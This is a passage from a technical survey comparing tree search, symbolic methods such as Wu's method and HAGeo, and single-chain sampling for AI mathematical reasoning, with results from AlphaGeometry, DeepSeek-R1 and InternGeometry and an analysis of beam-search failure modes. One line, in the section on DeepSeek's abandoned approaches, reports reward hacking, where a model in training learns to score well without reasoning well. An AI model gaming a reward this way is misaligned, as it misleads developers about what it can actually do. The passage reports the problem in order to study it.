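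In a separate test on GSM8K with 50 simulations, ReSCALE scored 60.1%. Removing the random Gumbel term lowered this by 1.7 points, and replacing sequential halving with AlphaZero's selection formula lowered it by 4.7. Llama 2 is an old, weak model, and newer ones solve nearly all of these problems without search, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. AlphaProof uses a formula of the same family without showing this decline. One likely reason is that it never has to commit to a step and can return to a neglected branch at any time. Lean also prevents a misleading value estimate from producing a wrong answer, though the estimate can still waste effort.

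## The case for symbolic methods and hand-written heuristics

In geometry, the deduction engine may prove enough on its own that a search doesn't need a language model. Supporters of symbolic methods argue that a program can choose auxiliary constructions by simple rules, or even at random, and make up for their lower quality by testing thousands of them. Algebraic methods don't need auxiliary constructions.

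Li and colleagues provide some support for the premise. Their engine alone solves 207 of the 231 textbook and competition problems in AlphaGeometry's larger test set, and their trained model adds only 16 more. Some of the problems the engine can't solve need auxiliary constructions. Better proposals wouldn't help with the others, which either don't fit its formal language or have so many points that it runs out of time.

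### Wu's method

In 1978, the mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published a method for proving geometry theorems with algebra. It gives every point coordinates, writes the premises and the conclusion as polynomial equations, and calculates whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The steps of the calculation are fixed, so the method needs no tree search.

*Lecture Notes 2*, from a university algebra course, illustrates the method with the theorem that the diagonals of a parallelogram bisect each other. Let AB be parallel to CD and AC parallel to BD, so that the diagonals are AD and BC, and let N be the point where they meet. Put A at (0, 0), B at (a, 0) and C at (b, c). The numbers a, b and c are free, and they determine D = (p, q) and N = (r, s). The premises become:

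- CD is parallel to AB: q − c = 0
- BD is parallel to AC: c(p − a) − bq = 0
- N lies on AD (using q = c): ps − cr = 0
- N lies on BC: (b − a)s − c(r − a) = 0

The conclusion AN = DN becomes g = 0, where g = p² + q² − 2pr − 2qs.

The first stage rearranges the premises so that each one introduces a single new variable. Adding b times the first premise to the second removes q. Multiplying the third by (b − a) and subtracting p times the fourth removes s. This leaves a triangular set:

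- f₁ = c(p − a − b)
- f₂ = q − c
- f₃ = c(p + a − b)r − acp
- f₄ = ps − cr

Ben Lynn, in *Euclid's Algorithm vs. Euclid's Geometry*, compares this with Gaussian elimination, except that the steps aren't reversible. For example, multiplying an equation by p can introduce false solutions where p = 0.

The second stage removes p, q, r and s from g in reverse order. Each step is a pseudo-division, which multiplies the polynomial by whatever factor avoids fractions and then subtracts a multiple of one of the premises.

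1. Multiply g by p, and use f₄ to replace ps with cr. This gives p(p² + q²) − 2r(p² + cq).
2. Multiply by c(p + a − b), and use f₃ to replace c(p + a − b)r with acp. This gives cp[(p + a − b)(p² + q²) − 2a(p² + cq)].
3. Use f₂ to replace q with c. This gives cp(p² + c²)(p − a − b).
4. The result is a multiple of f₁, so the remainder is zero.

The calculation proves that g is zero unless one of the factors it was multiplied by is zero. In an ordinary parallelogram p = a + b, so the theorem holds if a, c and a + b are all nonzero. If a = 0, A and B coincide. If c = 0, all the points lie on one line, and the diagonals no longer determine N. The third condition excludes parallelograms with D directly above or below A, but the theorem is true for these too, so the condition is only a by-product of the calculation. The method finds degenerate cases automatically, which is useful because Olympiad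 problems rarely state them.

A nonzero remainder usually means that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The exception is when the premises describe several distinct families of figures, in which case the full version of Wu's method separates the families and handles each in turn. In theory, the method can therefore decide every problem in IMO-AG-30.

The output is a proof because anyone can check the algebra, but it gives no geometric reason for the result. A person would point out that triangles ABN and DCN are congruent, because AB = DC and the angles at the ends of these sides are equal. Nothing in the four steps above corresponds to that idea. An olympiad problem has many more variables, and its intermediate polynomials can become too long for anyone to read.

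### What Wu's method solves

The AlphaGeometry paper reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems, more than any other earlier program. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, retested it and found that it solves 15. They also combined it with AlphaGeometry's engine and with the full AlphaGeometry system, in each case running the two programs side by side until either found a proof.

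| Method | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| Wu's method alone | 15 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry | 27 |

The first three rows imply that the engine and Wu's method solve only eight of the same problems. Their combination, which uses no neural network, scores between the average bronze medallist (19.3) and the average silver medallist (22.9). Wu's method adds two problems to AlphaGeometry's total: the third problem of 2021 and one half of the first problem of 2008, which the test set splits in two.

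Wu's method needed very little computation. On a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, it solved 14 of the 15 problems within five seconds each and the other in three minutes. On the problems it couldn't solve, it ran out of memory within five minutes.

This makes the earlier score of ten puzzling, because Trinh and colleagues had allowed 48 hours per problem. They apparently used the same program as Sinha and colleagues, Java Geometry Expert. Neither team explains the difference, but a time limit clearly didn't cause it. A more likely cause is how the problems were translated. Sinha and colleagues entered each problem by hand, and the equations depend on how a person constructs the figure. Lynn notes that the order in which the program eliminates variables also affects its speed. An awkward construction could therefore make the program run out of memory on a problem it would solve in seconds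 with a better one. Even 15 may be too low, since the program lacked the constructions needed to express four of the 30 problems.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed TongGeometry, say few researchers use Wu's method because its proofs are of limited interest to human readers and it needs a lot of time and memory. Trinh and colleagues add that AI researchers are more interested in search, which resembles human reasoning and applies to more subjects. Sinha and colleagues reply that the method is often faster than its reputation suggests, and that unreadable proofs are no reason to dismiss it.

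The reply is convincing for anyone who only wants to know whether a statement is true, but Wu's method works better as a complement than as a replacement. In Trinh and colleagues' tests on the 231 easier problems, it solved 75%, while AlphaGeometry's engine alone solved about 86%. Extra processors don't help it much, because it performs one fixed calculation instead of many independent attempts.

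### How HAGeo chooses points

Sinha and colleagues thought that purely traditional methods might eventually outperform AlphaGeometry. In December 2025, Duan, Liang and colleagues outperformed it on IMO-AG-30 with such a method, HAGeo, described in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. Like AlphaGeometry, HAGeo adds auxiliary points and runs a deduction engine, but it chooses the points by measuring the diagram.

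The program starts with a diagram in which every point has numerical coordinates. It rates a new point as promising if the point lies on a line or circle that wasn't used to define it. For example, in the triangle with vertices A = (8, 24), B = (0, 0) and C = (20, 0), the altitudes meet at H = (8, 4), and the midpoints of the sides are L = (10, 0), M = (14, 12) and N = (4, 12). The circle through L, M and N has centre (9, 7) and radius √50.

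The midpoint of AH is (8, 14). Its distance from the centre is √(1² + 7²) = √50, so it lies on the circle, although its definition doesn't mention the circle. HAGeo would therefore list it as a candidate. (Lying on line AH doesn't count, because every midpoint lies on its own segment.) The midpoint of HL is (9, 2), which is 5 units from the centre. It isn't on the circle, the line AH or any side of the triangle, so it fails the test.

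A coincidence like this often reflects a theorem, in this case the nine-point circle, and the engine may be able to prove and use it. HAGeo doesn't treat the measurement as proof, so a coincidence that holds only in one diagram wastes some time but doesn't add a false premise. Duan and colleagues also note that the test needs no new information, since deduction engines already consult the diagram, for example to check that three points aren't on one line.

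HAGeo has five geometric heuristics. They propose:

- the intersection of two lines, if at least one other line passes through it
- the intersection of a line and a circle, or of two circles, if at least three lines and circles meet there, including at least one line
- the midpoint of two points, if it lies on another line or circle
- the reflection of one point in another, if it lies on another line or circle
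- the foot of a perpendicular from a point to a line, if it lies on another line

Random constructions add variety. A separate rule lets HAGeo construct an existing point a second time as the intersection of other lines and circles, a technique AlphaGeometry2 also uses.

The search works as follows:

1. Run the engine on the original figure, and stop if it finds a proof.
2. List all the points that the heuristics suggest, choose one at random, and add it to the figure.
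3. Repeat stage 2 until there have been six rounds. The list changes each time, because each new point can create new coincidences.
4. Run the engine on the extended figure. If it fails, return to the original figure and make a new attempt.

HAGeo doesn't score partial solutions or keep a beam. Its attempts are independent, so they can run in parallel on ordinary processors.

### Random points and measured points

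With up to 4,096 attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30. A version that chose every point at random solved 25, and the engine alone solved 15. A former Olympiad gold medallist checked HAGeo's proofs by hand.

One of the 28 was the sixth problem of 2008, which TongGeometry could not solve without its value function. A circle with centre I touches the lines AB, BC, CD and DA of a quadrilateral ABCD. Two smaller circles are inscribed in triangles ABD and BCD, and the task is to prove that their common external tangents meet on the first circle. HAGeo's proof adds two points. E is the foot of the perpendicular from I to the line joining B to the centre of the circle in BCD, and F is the foot of the perpendicular from B to IC. The segment BI subtends a right angle at E, at F, and at the two points where the first circle touches AB and BC, so all four points lie on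 the circle with diameter BI. This gives the engine many equal angles to work with.

Three problems out of 30 is a small margin, and most of IMO-AG-30 is fairly easy by olympiad standards. Duan and colleagues therefore built HAGeo-409, which contains 409 competition problems. Each has a difficulty rating from 1 to 7, averaged across users of a Chinese platform for olympiad mathematics. The mean rating is 3.47, compared with 2.85 for IMO-AG-30. GPT-4o first translated the problems into HAGeo's formal language, but fewer than 20% of its translations were usable without human correction.

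| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | Random, 8,192 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 128 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 69 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 218 | 287 |

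The table's cleanest comparison is between HAGeo and random points, because both use the same engine and the same number of attempts. HAGeo's heuristics solve 59 more problems than random points at the smaller budget and 69 more at the larger one. Even with four times as many attempts, random points solve 45 fewer problems than HAGeo does at the smaller budget. Proposals that take little compute can therefore work very well, but the choice of points still matters.

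### How far the engine explains the lead over AlphaGeometry

The comparison with AlphaGeometry is harder to interpret because the systems differ in much more than how they choose points. HAGeo's engine averages 1.75 seconds on the IMO-AG-30 problems, while AlphaGeometry's averages 42.77 seconds on the same machine. HAGeo's engine can also reason about two points that coincide, which AlphaGeometry's can't.

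Because the engine was slow, Duan and colleagues had to run AlphaGeometry with a smaller search on HAGeo-409. They used a beam width of 16, 64 proposals per state and a depth of 8, instead of the original 512, 32 and 16. These settings allow at most 7,232 constructions, about 3% of the original maximum. At the engine's average speed, testing them all takes about 80 minutes on the 64-core machine, close to the 90-minute limit.

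The narrow beam also makes the ranking matter earlier. The original beam kept every first construction, but this one keeps only the top 16 of 64 before trying a second. A two-construction solution is therefore lost if the model ranks its first construction 17th or lower.

In Trinh and colleagues' own tests, reducing the beam width from 512 to 8 lowered AlphaGeometry's score on IMO-AG-30 from 25 to 21. If the narrow beam had the same proportional effect on HAGeo-409, AlphaGeometry would have solved roughly 210 problems at the original width instead of 177. That is slightly more than random points solved with 2,048 attempts, but far fewer than HAGeo's 263. The narrow beam could reduce the score more on harder problems.

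The time limit may also have handicapped AlphaGeometry. Duan and colleagues stopped each engine run after 60 seconds. AlphaGeometry's engine needs most of that time for an average problem before any points are added, so it probably failed to finish on many figures with added points. They were generous in other respects, giving AlphaGeometry's language model a separate hour and a half on a powerful graphics processor and adjusting the problems to match AlphaGeometry's format as closely as possible.

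The table gives another sign that the engine matters. AlphaGeometry and random points at 2,048 attempts solve the same number of problems in each of the three hardest groups. The difference of 27 comes entirely from problems rated below 4, where a stronger engine is likely to succeed after almost any reasonable construction.

HAGeo's results show that a fast engine and good heuristics can beat the first AlphaGeometry, but not that heuristics propose better points than a trained model. Running AlphaGeometry's language model with HAGeo's engine would show how much the model's proposals help. AlphaGeometry2 and TongGeometry, which combine trained models with faster engines, both solve all 30 problems in IMO-AG-30.

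### Why earlier heuristics solved only 18

Duan and colleagues blame fixed rules for the low score of the human-designed heuristics in AlphaGeometry's own tests. One rule, for example, looks for a midpoint M of AB and a midpoint N of CD, then adds the midpoint of AD, whether or not that point has any special property in the figure. A program with 18 such rules also can't propose anything outside them. HAGeo's heuristics apply a few basic constructions throughout the figure and use measurements to decide which results are worth trying.

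That can't be the whole explanation, because HAGeo's engine solves 25 problems with random points, which are also chosen without regard to the figure's special properties. The rest of the gap must come from the engine or from the wider range of constructions. A lack of computing is unlikely to be the cause, because the earlier heuristics had 375 worker-hours, enough for roughly 30,000 runs of an engine that takes 43 seconds per run, while HAGeo made only 4,096 attempts.

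The score of 18 is weak evidence against hand-written heuristics in general, because it comes from testing one set of rules from the older literature with one engine.

### The disputed AlphaGeometry proof

While comparing the systems, Duan and colleagues found an error in AlphaGeometry's published proof of the first problem of the 2020 Olympiad. They therefore credit AlphaGeometry with 24 solved problems instead of 25.

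The error is in the ninth step. The proof has established that

∠OPM = ∠ONM and ∠ODE = ∠ONE,

and it concludes that the angle between PO and AM equals the angle between DO and AZ. Since P, A and M lie on one line, the first of these angles is ∠OPM. Since A, Z, D and E also lie on one line, the second is ∠ODE. The conclusion therefore requires ∠ONM = ∠ONE, which holds if M, N and E lie on one line. The proof never establishes this.

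Duan and colleagues suspect a programming mistake. The engine's rules may be valid, but an exact checker is reliable only if the code that applies the rules and writes out the proof is also correct. The program stops searching as soon as the engine reports a proof, so AlphaGeometry might have found a correct proof if the false one hadn't ended the search. Without the disputed proof, AlphaGeometry and Wu's method together solve at least 26 problems.

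The case for exact checkers still holds after one error in 25 proofs, but the error is a good reason to add a second check. A small independent program could verify each step of a finished proof, and it would be much simpler than a fast engine that has to find the steps.

### Where the approach stops

HAGeo's success rate falls steeply as problems get harder. With 8,192 attempts, it solves 92.5% of the problems rated below 3, but only nine of the 65 rated 5 or higher. With four times as many attempts, it solves just three more in that group.

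Choosing points at random from a list is less likely to succeed when a proof needs more of them. Suppose HAGeo always has 100 candidates, chooses six different ones per attempt, and makes 8,192 attempts. If a proof needs two particular points, the search is almost certain to choose both in the same attempt at least once. If it needs three, the chance is about 64%, and if it needs four, about 3%. With 1,000 candidates, the chance is only 22% even for two points. The numerical test helps by shortening the list, but the chance still falls steeply with each extra point needed. A search that can recognise a good first point and build on it has an advantage on such problems, if its score is accurate enough.

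The approach also depends on features of geometry that many other subjects lack. A single diagram contains the position of every point, so a program can quickly test a huge number of possible facts before trying to prove any of them. The engine can then derive the consequences of a construction in seconds. An unfinished proof in Lean has no comparable diagram. A program can test some statements on small numbers, but these tests are little help in finding a general lemma or definition that would make the proof easier.

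Even within geometry, these methods don't cover everything. Wu's method extends to solid geometry and higher dimensions, but it requires premises and conclusions that can be written as equations. HAGeo's engine works with equalities and relations such as collinearity, so neither is designed for geometric inequalities or combinatorial geometry.

Ju and Dong (2026) similarly argue in *AI for Mathematics* that AlphaGeometry's design relies on a specialised symbolic engine and may not transfer to other subjects without major changes. A language model doesn't remove that dependence. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that building a powerful engine for a new subject takes deep expertise, and that combinatorics still lacks the formal groundwork. But a language model can propose steps in a subject where nobody has built an engine or knows what to measure.

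## The case for sampling without a search tree

A language model that can propose the steps of a solution may also be able to do the rest of the search, by learning to try an approach, check it and go back within one long answer. On this view, an outside program that scores and prunes the model's steps is unnecessary, and may even be harmful, because it can cut off a line of reasoning that the model would have repaired. If one answer isn't reliable enough, the simplest remedy is to sample several and take a vote.

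Much of the evidence comes from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes two reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1-Zero and R1.

### Search inside one answer

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more likely if they earn a reward. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program rewarded correct final answers and the right format. It ignored the reasoning in between. Training favors answer i according to its advantage,

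A_i = (r_i − m) / s,

where r_i is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Leaving the format aside, suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

The advantage applies to the whole answer, so if a correct answer contains a false start, a doubt and a recovery, training makes all three more likely. A process reward model (PRM) would have penalized the false start.

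R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers grew steadily longer. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark places where the model reconsiders what it has written.

In one example, an intermediate version of R1-Zero had to add up the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. It squared both sides twice and reached

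x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0.

The model then stopped and went back to the original equation. The quartic factors into (x² − x − a)(x² + x + 1 − a) = 0. The first factor gives only false solutions introduced by squaring, and the second gives the only valid solution, x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. A beam search that had pruned the quartic for its awkward form would have lost this route. In a single long answer, the quartic is still in the text and the model can return to it.

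Search within a chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, has no fixed width. The model can pursue one idea for thousands of tokens or sketch several in a paragraph, and it can backtrack by writing that it is doing so. Because each new token depends on the text before it, the model can also use its failed attempts to guide later ones. An ordinary beam search doesn't share information between states in this way.

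In the earlier example, first steps A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only C can lead to a solution. Three independent samples include C with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. A model that recognizes each dead end and never repeats one will reach C by its third attempt.

Models don't always abandon a failed approach when reasoning in a single chain. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested R1 on a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. R1 retried failed combinations more often than people or OpenAI's o1 did. *DeepSeek-R1* also acknowledges that R1's reasoning sometimes gets stuck on a wrong path. An early mistake stays in the model's context and may mislead the reasoning that follows. Because a model writes one token at a time, a single chain also can't use many processors at once as easily as a beam can.

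### Independent samples and a vote

Restarting from the problem is one way to escape a trap. Majority voting does this for every sample, needs no score, and can run all the samples in parallel.

Voting amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer. Suppose a problem has only two plausible answers, and the model gives the correct one with probability 0.6. A vote among five samples is right 68% of the time, and a vote among 25 about 85%. If the probability is 0.4, the figures are 32% and 15%, so more samples make the result worse. When the wrong answers are spread out, the correct one can win with less than half the votes, but it still has to be the most common.

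DeepSeek tested voting on AIME 2024 with GPT-4o and with smaller models that it had trained to imitate R1 on 800,000 examples:

| Model | One answer | Vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| Imitation of R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 52.7% |
| Imitation of R1, 7 billion | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| Imitation of R1, 32 billion | 72.6% | 83.3% |

GPT-4o gains little from voting, presumably because the correct answer is seldom its most common one. The two smallest models distilled from R1 gain 24 and 28 points. With voting, the seven-billion-parameter model scores higher than R1 does with a single answer per problem (79.8%), though the test has only 30 problems.

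Voting raised R1's score to 86.7%. On 90.0% of the problems, at least one of R1's 64 answers was correct, so perfect selection among them would solve only one more problem than voting did. A learned score can therefore add almost nothing when choosing among these answers, although a search guided by one might still produce better samples.

Long reasoning helped more than voting among short answers. On 366 problems from 2024 competitions, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. It used fewer than 7,000 on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens, and voting among 16 of its answers barely helped, even though together they took more tokens than R1 used. DeepSeek attributes this to independent samples being unable to build on each other. The two models were also trained very differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate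 that cause.

Voting is of little use for proofs because two proofs of the same theorem are rarely identical. A system that samples proofs therefore needs a checker or a judge to choose among them.

### Why DeepSeek gave up PRMs and tree search

DeepSeek tried both a PRM and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), and *DeepSeek-R1* lists them as unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons for dropping the PRM:

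- It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from a model may be poor, and labels from people are too expensive at scale.
- A learned reward invites reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without reasoning well. Retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more compute and complicates the process.

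To use MCTS, DeepSeek had the model divide its answers into marked steps and used a value function to guide the search. DeepSeek planned to train both the model and the value function on the answers the search found, then repeat, as AlphaZero does. But text offers far more possible continuations than a chess position. DeepSeek limited the number of continuations per state, which could leave the search stuck among mediocre options. The value function was also hard to train, and because it guided every step of the search, its weakness limited how much the model could improve from each round of training.

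These objections are mostly about training. *DeepSeek-R1* says that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and can help guide a search, and that MCTS with an already trained value function can improve results at inference. It also suggests that voting or MCTS could complement R1's long reasoning, and warns against concluding that the abandoned methods can't work.

AlphaProof also shows that the loop can succeed when Lean checks every step. DeepSeek searched over free text, where no program could check every step, and this is a plausible reason for the different outcomes.

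### InternGeometry: one agent and an exact engine

InternGeometry, which Zhao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, applies the same idea to olympiad geometry. It is an agent, a language model that acts through a tool, here a proof engine, and uses the results to choose its next action. It solved 44 problems in IMO-AG-50 with up to 256 attempts per problem. Each attempt had up to 200 turns in which the model adds a construction or proposes a statement for the engine to prove. The engine keeps the figure and all proved statements for later turns. A memory module keeps the earlier actions and their outcomes, along with the engine's full latest reply, but drops most of the reasoning.

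Simple rules guard against the repetition that hampered R1 in the elements game. The system rejects an output and samples again if the model repeats an earlier action, reasons for too long, produces no valid action, or uses the same type of action too many times in a row.

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system to measure their contributions:

| Version | Solved, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 44 |
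| Without the rejection rules | 38 |
| Without proposed statements | 35 |
| Without proposed statements or long written reasoning | 23 |
| Without the compressed memory | 20 |

The memory matters most because an average attempt produces about 90,000 tokens, which the model evidently can't use well without a summary. For the same total number of turns, results also improved faster with a limit of 200 turns per attempt than with a limit of 64. This supports the claim that an agent learns about a problem as it works, which it can't do through independent short samples.

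The researchers first trained the model to imitate about 7,000 worked examples, after which it solved 22 of the 50 problems. They then used reinforcement learning on about 6,000 generated problems, adjusting the difficulty so that the model would earn a reward about half the time. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average size of the advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)). This is 1 when p = 0.5 but only 0.44 when p = 0.05, so the model learns most from problems of medium difficulty. Training on the same problems without this schedule gave a score of 38, and training only on hard ones gave 24.

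A turn earned a reward only if the attempt ended in a proof and the turn itself was useful. A proposed statement counted as useful if the engine proved it, and a construction counted as useful if the final proof used it. Like a PRM, this scheme rewards individual steps, but the rewards come from fixed rules and an exact engine. DeepSeek's worry about reward hacking applies much less here because there is no learned judge to exploit.

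InternGeometry's 13,000 training examples are about 0.004% of the 300 million used for AlphaGeometry2. That percentage overstates the difference in training data, because InternGeometry started from a 32-billion-parameter model that could already reason about mathematics, and its examples are much longer. Measured in tokens, its geometry training was still only about 0.2% of AlphaGeometry2's, at 1.9 billion against as many as a trillion.

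InternGeometry solved two problems that AlphaGeometry2 didn't, the sixth problems of 2018 and 2023. The 2018 problem, about a quadrilateral ABCD, has a proof without inversion, as AlphaGeometry2's developers had thought possible. InternGeometry placed a point T on AC so that ∠BDA = ∠TDC, then reflected T in each side.

### How AI systems produced the major proofs of 2026

Several leading provers of 2025 still relied on search outside the model, such as MCTS in *Aristotle* and beam search in Seed-Geometry. In 2026, AI systems proved some of the most famous open statements in mathematics, and the published accounts describe several methods.

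Working in parallel, OpenAI's agents proved in September that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reports that the company ran thousands of agents. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the agents finished about 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, an exact proof checker, and verify it.

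The results that OpenAI released in October, which at least partly answer 372 open problems, come closer to sampling without a tree. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took as much compute as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, but that figure doesn't show whether the model wrote one long chain of thought or several in parallel.

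Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was about 9%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results, and by October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. It published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders know little about how the agent worked on the other 362. OpenAI also says that one of the most important results, a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the critical strip, did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the proof needed far more compute.

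In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers, as Williams (2026) describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the work from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because a person guided some of the work, the proof is a poor test of what a model can do by sampling alone.

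### The reply from advocates of search

Advocates of search can argue that most of these systems do search. InternGeometry makes up to 256 attempts and keeps one that its engine accepts, which is best-of-N with an exact checker. The Navier–Stokes agents explored in parallel on a much larger scale. A learned model that chooses among finished answers also does part of what a score does in beam search.

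Checkers are still used, though some of their work has moved into training, where they determine which answers earn a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* stresses that R1-Zero's success depended heavily on the reliability of that reward. Lean also certifies many of the leading proofs, and a long proof written by a model is hard to trust without such a check.

This reply is right about the word "search", but it doesn't settle whether an outside program should judge unfinished solutions and stop the weak ones. Neither voting nor a checker that is given only complete proofs does this. InternGeometry's rejection rules come closest, but they test for repetition and bad form, not for how promising an attempt is.

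On that narrower question, the claim that pruning is harmful looks too strong, because Gambit and value-guided search both improved on plain voting in most tests, although only with reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters. Small models may also be worse at searching within an answer. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and their longer answers tended to become repetitive. Size isn't the only factor, though, since a 7-billion-parameter model already specialized in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after similar training, while its standard version scored 7.9%.

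The October results are good evidence that the strongest models can solve many hard problems without an elaborate external search. They don't show whether such a search would have found the same proofs with less compute, or solved some of the roughly 3,600 problems that the model didn't.

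## How accurate a score must be before search helps

How well an outside program's score ranks unfinished solutions largely determines whether the program should prune them. Researchers in machine translation encountered this problem first. A wider beam examines more translations and finds ones to which the model assigns higher probability, but beyond a certain width the translations get worse.

### Likelier but worse translations

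In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested beam search on eight language pairs. The best beam width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian, and wider beams produced worse translations, mainly because the translations became too short. Dividing each translation's score by its length moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, but quality still fell at larger widths. The effect got its name from *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018).

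The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) defines two kinds of translation error. A search error occurs when the search misses the highest-scoring translation, and a model error occurs when the model scores a worse translation above a better one. A wider beam can reduce only search errors.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured both kinds of error on 2,169 English sentences translated into German. Their exact search always finds the most probable translation. It starts with the result of a beam search and drops any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. This never discards the most probable translation, because adding words can only lower the probability.

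| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing every search error made the translations far worse, because the model's most probable output was empty for about half of the sentences.

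Suppose a model gives each word of a good 30-word translation a probability of 0.8. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.8^30, or about 0.001, so an empty translation scores higher if the model gives at least a 0.2% chance to stopping immediately. A narrow beam discards the empty translation at the first step because many first words are more probable than stopping, but a wide beam may keep it until every other candidate is less probable. Ordinary beam search works in translation partly because its search errors hide the model's errors. For this reason, *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) suggests that the search errors may be helpful.

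A bias toward short text caused most of the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted the exact search to translations of the same length as the human one, it scored 37.9 on about half of the test set, compared with 37.0 for the width-10 beam. With length fixed, finding a more probable translation helped a little.

Other biases produce the same pattern. Ott, Auli and colleagues found in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) that an English–French system copied the English sentence instead of translating it 2.6% of the time at beam width 1 and 3.5% at width 20. A copy starts with an improbable word, which only a wide beam keeps, but each later word is easy to predict. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) reports that wider beams also make multilingual systems produce more output in the wrong language.

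Better training can reduce both kinds of error, as *Jam or Cream First?* (2022) reports for an alternative training objective called SCONES. When the best translation is also the most probable by a clear margin, even a narrow beam is likely to find it.

### How selection amplifies noise

Even an unbiased score can mislead a search if it is noisy. Picking the highest-scoring candidate favours those whose scores are too high by chance, and the largest overestimate tends to grow with the number of candidates. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) use this effect to derive a limit on how wide a beam should be.

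They model the score of candidate i as

R_i = μ_i + ε_i,

where μ_i is its true quality and ε_i is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise follows a normal distribution and is independent for each candidate. The derivation then runs as follows:

1. Among n candidates, one is correct and has quality μ_c. The other n − 1 are wrong and all have quality μ_w. The gap between them is Δ = μ_c − μ_w.
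2. The correct candidate has an average score of μ_c, because its noise averages out to zero.
3. The best-scoring wrong candidate owes its place to luck. When n is large, its average score is about μ_w + σ√(2 ln(n − 1)).
4. This stays below the correct candidate's average only if Δ > σ√(2 ln(n − 1)).
5. Solving for n gives the largest useful pool, 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

In these searches, a beam search of width k keeps k partial solutions and generates k continuations of each, so the pool has k² candidates. The largest useful width is therefore the square root of the limit on pool size, rounded down.

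| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

The limit rises steeply because the ratio is squared inside an exponential. Halving the noise takes Δ/σ from 1 to 2 and roughly triples the pool. Halving it again allows a pool of nearly 3,000. Dalal and colleagues therefore advise developers to work on improving the score before widening the beam.

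The square-root formula is only rough for small pools. With 15 wrong candidates, it gives the luckiest one a bonus of 2.33σ, but the true average is about 1.74σ. So even under its own assumptions, the table overstates how accurate a score must be at the widths people commonly use.

### Perplexity and a PRM compared

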